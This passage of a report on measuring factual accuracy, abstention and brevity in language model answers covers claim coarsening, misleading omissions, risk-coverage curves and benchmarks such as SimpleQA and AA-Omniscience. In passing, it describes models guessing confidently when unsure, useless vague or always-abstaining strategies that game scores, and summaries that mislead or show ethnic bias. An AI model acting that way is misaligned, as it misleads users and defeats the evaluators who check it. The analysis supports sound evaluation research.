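### Replacing weak claims with coarser ones

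Conformal filters delete claims that seem doubtful, but a claim often has a part worth keeping. Goren and colleagues' method instead states a claim at the most specific level that passes a confidence threshold. They give the example of Google's chatbot Bard, which claimed in 2023 that the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside our solar system. Another telescope had done so nearly two decades earlier, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value after the error. The less specific claim "JWST has taken pictures of exoplanets" would have been true and shorter.

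For longer texts, their method splits a draft into single claims, replaces the doubtful ones and has the model put the text back together. To measure what is lost, the researchers estimate how many people or things fit each claim:

informativeness = 1 − log(number that fit the claim) / log(number of that type)

Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, so the less specific claim keeps about 70% of the information.

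The researchers used the area under the risk-coverage curve to compare deleting claims and replacing them. Coverage is the share of information kept, and a smaller area means fewer errors for the same amount of information. Compared with deleting claims, replacing them reduced the area by 35.6% for biographies written by GPT-5.2, by an average of 21% for biographies written by all five models, and by an average of 13% for a broader set of questions. DRAG, which compares several sampled answers, did much worse on these long texts than on single facts. At the same coverage, its error rate was 16 points higher than the new method's for biographies and 26 points higher for the broader questions.

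Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, found a much smaller advantage over deletion. Their software keeps each claim, makes it coarser or removes it, depending on how well the available evidence supports it. They tested it on 11,705 claims by GPT-5.4. In the table, a supported claim earns 1 point, or 0.6 if it is coarser, and an unsupported claim loses 1. The last column gives the score per hundred original claims.

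| Method | Shown claims with support (%) | Detail kept (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 92.3 | 100 | 84.6 |
| Abstain on whole answers | 98.3 | 62.9 | 60.7 |
| Delete weak claims | 98.8 | 92.5 | 90.2 |
| Keep, coarsen or delete | 98.7 | 93.8 | 91.3 |

Abstaining on whole answers was worse than doing nothing because it discarded many good claims along with the bad. Coarsening beat deletion by only about one point. Judging by the figures, the software coarsened about 260 claims and deleted 620, so coarsening had little chance to make a difference. Coarsening also let through a few more unsupported claims than deletion did, and deletion would score higher with an error penalty above about 9. Goren and colleagues found a larger benefit from coarsening, probably because they averaged over many thresholds, including strict ones that affect far more claims, and because most of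 their models made more errors to begin with.

Neither team set a length limit, but their approach suits the problem of choosing claims when space is limited. Suppose claim B has a coarser 12-word version that is true with probability 0.95, earns 60% of the credit if true, and loses the full amount if false. When B counts triple, the coarser version scores 0.95 × 1.8 − 0.05 × 3 = 1.56, compared with 1.20 for the precise one. With A, it scores 2.52 in 24 words, more than any pair considered so far. If B has only ordinary weight, A and C are still the best choice.

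### True sentences that mislead

All these methods judge claims mostly one at a time, but a text can mislead even if every claim in it is true. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, give the example of a supplier that passed every electrical safety inspection but took nine days to answer urgent repair calls. A summary that mentions only the inspections contains no error but could still lead a buyer to the wrong choice.

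They tested this with 60 decision problems, each with three options and twelve facts. Five facts supported the best option, three favored a competitor and four were irrelevant. Software condensed a discussion of these facts into a short memory, and a language model used it to choose an option. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, chose correctly 73.1% of the time with all the facts and 42.2% with none. With a limited memory, it chose correctly 72.6% of the time when the most relevant facts were kept and 64.5% when facts were kept at random.

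Keeping the most relevant facts worked well on average but failed badly in some cases, because misleading facts are usually relevant too. When everyone in the discussion knew the misleading facts and each helpful fact was known to only one member, this method did 20 to 32 points worse than keeping the rarest facts. Overall, though, keeping the rarest facts scored about the same as choosing at random. Performance depended on how strongly the remaining facts favored the best option. In an older set of problems, Qwen chose the right answer 5.6% of the time when its memory held only the facts that everyone knew, far less often than when its memory was empty.

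The space-filling example can account for this if claims that depend on each other are scored jointly. Suppose A is misleading without a condition stated in C, and a misleading claim counts as false. If B counts triple, A and B together score −1 + 1.20 = 0.20, down from 2.16. B and C now score highest of the three original pairs, with 2.00. A is left out because it needs C to avoid misleading the reader, and including both leaves no room for B.

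Coarsening can also make room for both sides. "Passed safety checks but slow on urgent repairs" takes eight words and would give the buyer a fairer picture than a full statement of either fact alone.

A developer can look for misleading omissions by checking whether people or models make the same decision from the short text as from the full source. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* uses this kind of test on financial summaries. The test needs a baseline, because a model that read the full source a second time changed its decision about 6% to 7% of the time.

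Some omissions mislead only when they form a pattern across many answers. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) examined Apple's summaries of 200 generated news stories. The summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time if the person was White, 64% if Black and more than 80% if Hispanic or Asian. Each summary could be accurate, and a reader would notice the difference only by comparing many of them.

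## How should coverage, brevity and error be scored together?

Suppose two systems are given the same 100 questions. System X answers all of them and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. System Y gets 50 right, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 40. The guessing rate in the table is the share of wrong answers among the questions a system did not answer correctly.

| Measure | X | Y | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
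| Accuracy | 60% | 50% | X |
| Coverage | 100% | 60% | Depends on the errors |
| Selective risk | 40% | 16.7% | Y |
| Guessing rate | 40 of 40, or 100% | 10 of 50, or 20% | Y |
| Score, λ = 0.2 | 52 | 48 | X |
| Score, λ = 1 | 20 | 40 | Y |

X has 10 more right answers and 30 more wrong ones than Y, as if it had answered every question Y abstained on and been right 25% of the time. Y scores higher once the error penalty exceeds 1/3, because an answer then needs more than a 25% chance of being right to be worth giving.

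Any one of these figures can be misleading on its own. A system that gets 99 questions right and one wrong has a guessing rate of 100%, the same as X's, because it guessed on the only question it failed.

Coverage can mislead even when it nearly matches the share of problems a model can solve, because the model may attempt the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model to decide which mathematics problems to attempt and which to pass to a stronger system. It chose to attempt 82.4% of them and could solve 81.8%, but only 79.0% of its decisions were correct. Attempting every problem would have been slightly better, with 81.8% of decisions correct. A version trained with reinforcement learning decided correctly 87.8% of the time.

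### Risk-coverage curves

X and Y are each a single point on a plot of selective risk against coverage. With a confidence score for every answer, software can work out how a system would do at any level of caution. It ranks the answers from most to least confident and calculates the selective risk of the first answer, the first two, and so on. Plotting these risks gives the risk-coverage curve. If X ranked its answers perfectly, its curve would stay at 0% until all 60 right answers were included, then rise to 40% as the wrong ones were added. Rabanser studies the gap between a system's real curve and this ideal one, and traces it to five sources, including errors in the ranking.

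Researchers often compare curves by the area under each one, which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that a worse system can have a smaller area, even though a smaller area is meant to indicate a better system.

An invented example shows why. Two systems each give ten answers, ranked by confidence. System A is wrong on its most confident answer and its two least confident. System B is wrong on the answers ranked 4th, 6th, 7th and 8th. A is more accurate and also ranks its answers better, since the wrong answer ranks above the right one in 7 of A's 21 pairs of one wrong and one right answer, compared with 9 of B's 24. The table gives percentages as software shows more of the answers.

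| Answers shown | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, errors among shown answers | 100 | 50 | 33 | 25 | 20 | 17 | 14 | 13 | 22 | 30 | 32 |
| B, errors among shown answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 20 | 33 | 43 | 50 | 44 | 40 | 26 |
| A, errors among all ten | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 13 |
| B, errors among all ten | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 19 |

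The first two rows give selective risk, and B has the better average across them. A's single confident error accounts for 29 of its 32 points because, at low coverage, few other answers dilute it.

Traub and colleagues divide the errors by the number of all questions instead, as in the last two rows, and call the result generalized risk. Its average puts A ahead. The new average also has a simple meaning. If someone picks two answers at random, it is about half the chance that both are wrong, or that one is wrong and has the higher confidence. (With only ten answers, the match is rough.)

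When the researchers ranked 13 ways of measuring confidence on six datasets, switching from the old area to the new one changed the top three on five of them. In one image-recognition test, the old area gave a better score to a method that was less accurate and ranked its answers less well. The better method scored worse mainly because of a few very confident errors out of 446, and the images behind such errors were often ambiguous or mislabeled. The old area therefore magnifies the effect of mistakes in the answer key, and tests of factual knowledge also contain such mistakes.

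Selective risk is still the right figure for a user who wants to know how far to trust a displayed answer, but averaging it over many thresholds causes problems. Either average also includes thresholds that no sensible developer would choose, so Traub and colleagues suggest measuring the area under only the relevant part of the curve. A developer who already knows the error penalty can skip the area and find the point on the curve with the best score.

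A model that abstains only by writing "I don't know" yields only one point on the curve of error against coverage. Researchers can get the rest of the curve by making the model guess after each abstention, as Zong and colleagues did.

### The F-score on SimpleQA

SimpleQA sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Its F-score combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share of its attempts that are right, using the harmonic mean, which stays low if either share is low. SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned set of 1,000 of the questions that Google researchers released in 2025, uses the same score. With c correct answers and A attempts on n questions, it simplifies to

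F = 2c / (n + A)

X scores 120/200, or 60%, and Y scores 100/160, or 62.5%. The formula implies a threshold for guessing. One more attempt, with a chance q of being right, adds 2q to the top on average and 1 to the bottom. This raises the score when

q > c / (n + A) = F / 2.

Y should therefore guess whenever it is more than about 31% sure. The threshold cannot exceed 50%, so the F-score doesn't suit uses in which errors do serious harm. The threshold also falls as the model gets worse. A model with an F-score of 20% should guess whenever it is more than 10% sure, even though a model that knows so little has the most reason to abstain.

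The F-score penalizes errors only mildly, as shown by two OpenAI models that Kalai and colleagues compared on SimpleQA. GPT-5-mini would get about 23% and o4-mini 21%, even though o4-mini made 56 more errors per hundred questions. With an error penalty of 1, they would score −5 and −56.

### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a test that penalizes errors directly. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and has 6,000 questions in six areas, including law, health and software engineering. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. Abstentions count as 0, which makes it the same as the threshold rule's score with λ = 1. X would get 20 and Y would get 40.

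When the test came out in November 2025, only three models scored above 0, and the best of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored 0 and come fourth. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), Grok 4 was the most accurate, while Claude models had the lowest guessing rates.

The company calls the guessing rate the "hallucination rate". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

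wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

If a grader marks "1958" as a partial answer, that answer improves this rate exactly as much as "I don't know" would. The rate then doesn't penalize the model for being less specific, but it also gives no credit for the year.

In October 2026 the company updated the test by removing questions that had become too easy or were already public, adding new ones and rewording ambiguous ones. Most models score lower on the new version, so older results aren't comparable. The table shows guessing rates on the new version, from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

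| Model and effort setting | Date reported | Guessing rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | October 28, 2026 | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | October 28, 2026 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | October 28, 2026 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | October 28, 2026 | 50 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, max | November 17, 2026 | 55 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | November 17, 2026 | 59 |

Newer models don't always guess less. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had cut OpenAI's guessing rate from 92% to 51% on the older version of the test without losing accuracy, but two months later Astra's successor was guessing more than Astra had.

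A model with a high guessing rate doesn't necessarily make many errors, because an accurate model has fewer questions left to guess on. GPT-6.2 Astra had fewer left than most models, since it was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy. Claude Fable 5.1, an earlier model, got 68% of the questions right and had a main score of 46, which implies that it got about 22% wrong. That is roughly 69% of the questions it didn't get right, a higher guessing rate than any in the table, yet its main score was among the best.

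The published figures are detailed enough to estimate how three of the models would do with other error penalties.

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65 | about 17 | 65 | 48 | about −90 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | about 5 | 58 | 54 | about 15 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | about 2 | 48 | 46 | about 30 |

Each model comes first at one of the three penalties. The models weren't told about the penalty of 9 when they answered, and Opus might abstain more if told. But most models in earlier tests responded only weakly to a stated penalty, so a developer shouldn't assume that Opus would.

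Artificial Analysis also uses the test in its Intelligence Index, an overall ranking of models. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index and avoiding hallucination another 5% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If the hallucination part is scored as 100% minus the guessing rate, Y would earn 9 of the 15 available points and X would earn 6. A model that always abstained would earn 5, one point less than X earns with 60 right answers.

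### Scores for longer text

The simplest measure for a biography or a summary is factual precision, the share of its facts that a checker can confirm. It doesn't measure how much the text says, so a text that states only one safe fact scores 100%.

F1@K, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, adds a target number of facts, K. If S facts have support and N don't, then

precision = S / (S + N)

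recall = S / K, up to a maximum of 1

and F1@K is their harmonic mean. A text with no supported facts scores 0.

| Text | Supported facts | Unsupported facts | Factual precision | F1@5 | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe fact | 1 | 0 | 100% | 33% | 3% |
| Short biography | 4 | 1 | 80% | 80% | 12% |
| Long biography | 45 | 5 | 90% | 95% | 79% |

The target has to match the length limit. A 50-word reply has room for perhaps five facts, so a target of 64 facts would give even a perfect reply a score of about 14%. A target of 5 gives the one-fact biography a low score and the short biography a fair one. Researchers could set the target, K, for each limit by counting the facts that careful human writers fit into the same number of words.

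Up to the target, F1@K equals 2S / (K + S + N), which has the same form as the SimpleQA score and so the same threshold for guessing. A writer below the target raises the expected score by adding any claim whose probability of being true is more than half the current score. For the short biography, a claim with a 45% chance of being true would be worth adding. F1@K is 0 for both "I don't know" and a biography whose facts are all invented, so researchers have to count those two cases separately.

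### Three empty strategies

If a useless system can score well on a measure, that measure needs to be paired with another. Three useless systems are convenient for testing measures. The first always abstains. The second is always vague, answering every question about a date with "in the last thousand years" and filling biographies with claims such as "had parents". The third is always terse, giving a bare, definite answer to every question, with no hedge, correction or abstention, and writing one safe fact when asked for a biography.

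The table assumes that the terse system gets 60 of 100 short questions right, like X, and has no useful confidence score, so its answers come in random order. It also assumes that the judge accepts any true answer, however vague. The last two rows show the biography measures.

| Measure | Always abstain | Always vague | Always terse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Selective risk | No value | 0% | 40% |
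| Guessing rate | 0% | No value | 100% |
| Right minus wrong | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| F-score | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Average selective risk | No value | 0% | 40% |
| Average generalized risk | No value | 0% | 20% |
| Right minus wrong, weighted by informativeness | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Factual precision | No value | 100% | 100% |
| F1@5 | 0% | 100% | 33% |

The vague system scores perfectly on nearly every measure. A judge that accepts only exact answers would fail it, but would also reject "1958" for Mark Bils. It's better to weight correct answers by how informative they are, as Ellinger and Groh do. F1@K needs a similar weight, because it counts five uninformative facts as much as five informative ones.

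The abstaining system gets the lowest possible guessing rate. On an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience leaderboard, a small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%. A model of that size can't know many of the answers, so it must have declined most of the questions.

The short-answer measures do not penalize the terse system for leaving out a warning. X's 40 errors would count the same if each began with "probably", and its score would not change if a question had a false premise that the answer key repeated. Detecting omitted warnings requires different questions and a different marking scheme.

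Confidence scores can also be perfectly calibrated without helping to decide which answers to show. In *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026), Subramani, Goyal and colleagues consider a model that is right half the time. Assigning 50% confidence to every answer gives perfect calibration. Assigning 75% to every right answer and 25% to every wrong one is more useful because it separates the two, but it gives a calibration error of 25 points.

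The proposed alternative, EURO, gives credit for showing right answers and withholding wrong ones, weighted by how much an error matters, and divides the total by what a perfect system would earn. Averaged over all weights, a system that always reports 50% confidence scores 0.75 and a perfect system scores 1. But when errors matter a lot, EURO gives a high score to a system that never shows an answer. In the same example, such a system scores 0.9 at a confidence threshold of 0.9.

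### A protocol for short answers

It's better to compare results at several fixed length limits than to subtract points for each word. A penalty on every word changes when a model should abstain, so a single total would mix up caution with wordiness. Most parts of the protocol below exist in published work, but the combination is a proposal.

Researchers would ask a model the same questions under four conditions: no word limit, a 50-word limit, a ten-word limit, and a form or menu with a null option. Chen and colleagues have varied word limits, and Lee has compared free answers with menus. Artificial Analysis also runs fixed-menu tests, including a version of AA-Omniscience and a set of multiple-choice questions with an option to decline. Nobody seems to have tested one set of factual questions under all four conditions. The model's allowance for hidden reasoning should stay the same throughout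 and be large enough that it rarely runs out. Unfinished replies should be counted separately, as Jiang, Fang and Yu already do for mathematics.

The next proposed step is to draw a risk-coverage curve at each length limit, using the same confidence signal and a forced guess after every abstention, and to mark where the model's own decisions fall on the plot. If the curves for ten words and for no limit are the same but the model answers more questions at ten words, the limit has made it less cautious, and a higher threshold in the software can correct that. If the ten-word curve is higher, the model has become less accurate or worse at telling its good answers from its bad ones, and no threshold will fully fix this.

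Graders should sort each reply into one of several groups, such as correct and exact, correct but coarse, wrong, abstention, request for clarification, or unreadable. Yona and colleagues have published answer keys with several levels of detail, so this grading is feasible. Reporting the groups separately lets readers choose their own penalty for errors and value for coarse answers. A summary could give total scores for error penalties of 1, 3 and 9.

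Some questions should contain false premises and be paired with similar questions whose premises are true. Correcting a false premise would count as a right answer, and objecting to a true one would count as an error. Published tests usually measure the handling of false premises separately from factual knowledge. Comparing answers given under a stated length limit, under a cut-off the model doesn't know about, and with explicit permission to correct mistakes would show why any corrections disappear.

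A model could score well under a ten-word limit by writing thirty words, so researchers have to count violations of the limit. Automatic checks of this sort are common. IFBench, for example, tests whether models follow 58 kinds of instruction that software can verify. We propose grading each reply that exceeds the limit twice, once in full and once after cutting it at the limit. The second grade shows what a user would get from a product that cuts replies off there.

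The automatic judge also needs testing, especially on hedged answers. Suppose that 20 of Y's 60 answers are hedged, and that 12 of these are right and 8 wrong. A judge that wrongly counts every hedged answer as an abstention would record 38 right answers and 2 wrong ones, so Y's selective risk would appear to be 5% instead of 16.7%.

One way to catch this is to give the judge pairs of replies such as "1958" and "Probably 1958", which should get the same verdict on correctness. The judge should also count "I don't know, but perhaps May 19" as an answer. Artificial Analysis's published AA-Symmetry test similarly checks whether a model's decision stays the same when its options are reordered or reworded. Applying this idea to a judge of hedged answers is a proposal. People should also grade a sample of replies from every length limit, because a judge that works well on paragraphs may do badly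 on three-word replies.

Before testing any model, researchers should score the three empty strategies with the full procedure. If always giving an answer as vague as "in the last thousand years" scores higher than a real system, the scoring needs to change.

Here are invented results for 100 questions, with a correct year worth 0.54 points and an error penalty of 1.

| Limit | Exact and right | Year only, right | Wrong | Abstained | Score |
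|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 45.4 |
| Ten words | 55 | 0 | 25 | 20 | 30.0 |

Under the ten-word limit, the model replaced ten correct years and ten abstentions with five right answers and fifteen wrong ones. On a test that accepts only exact answers, its accuracy would rise from 50% to 55%. Researchers could investigate why by making the model guess on the same 20 questions without a limit. If it also gets five right that way, the limit made it more willing to guess but didn't change how much it knew.
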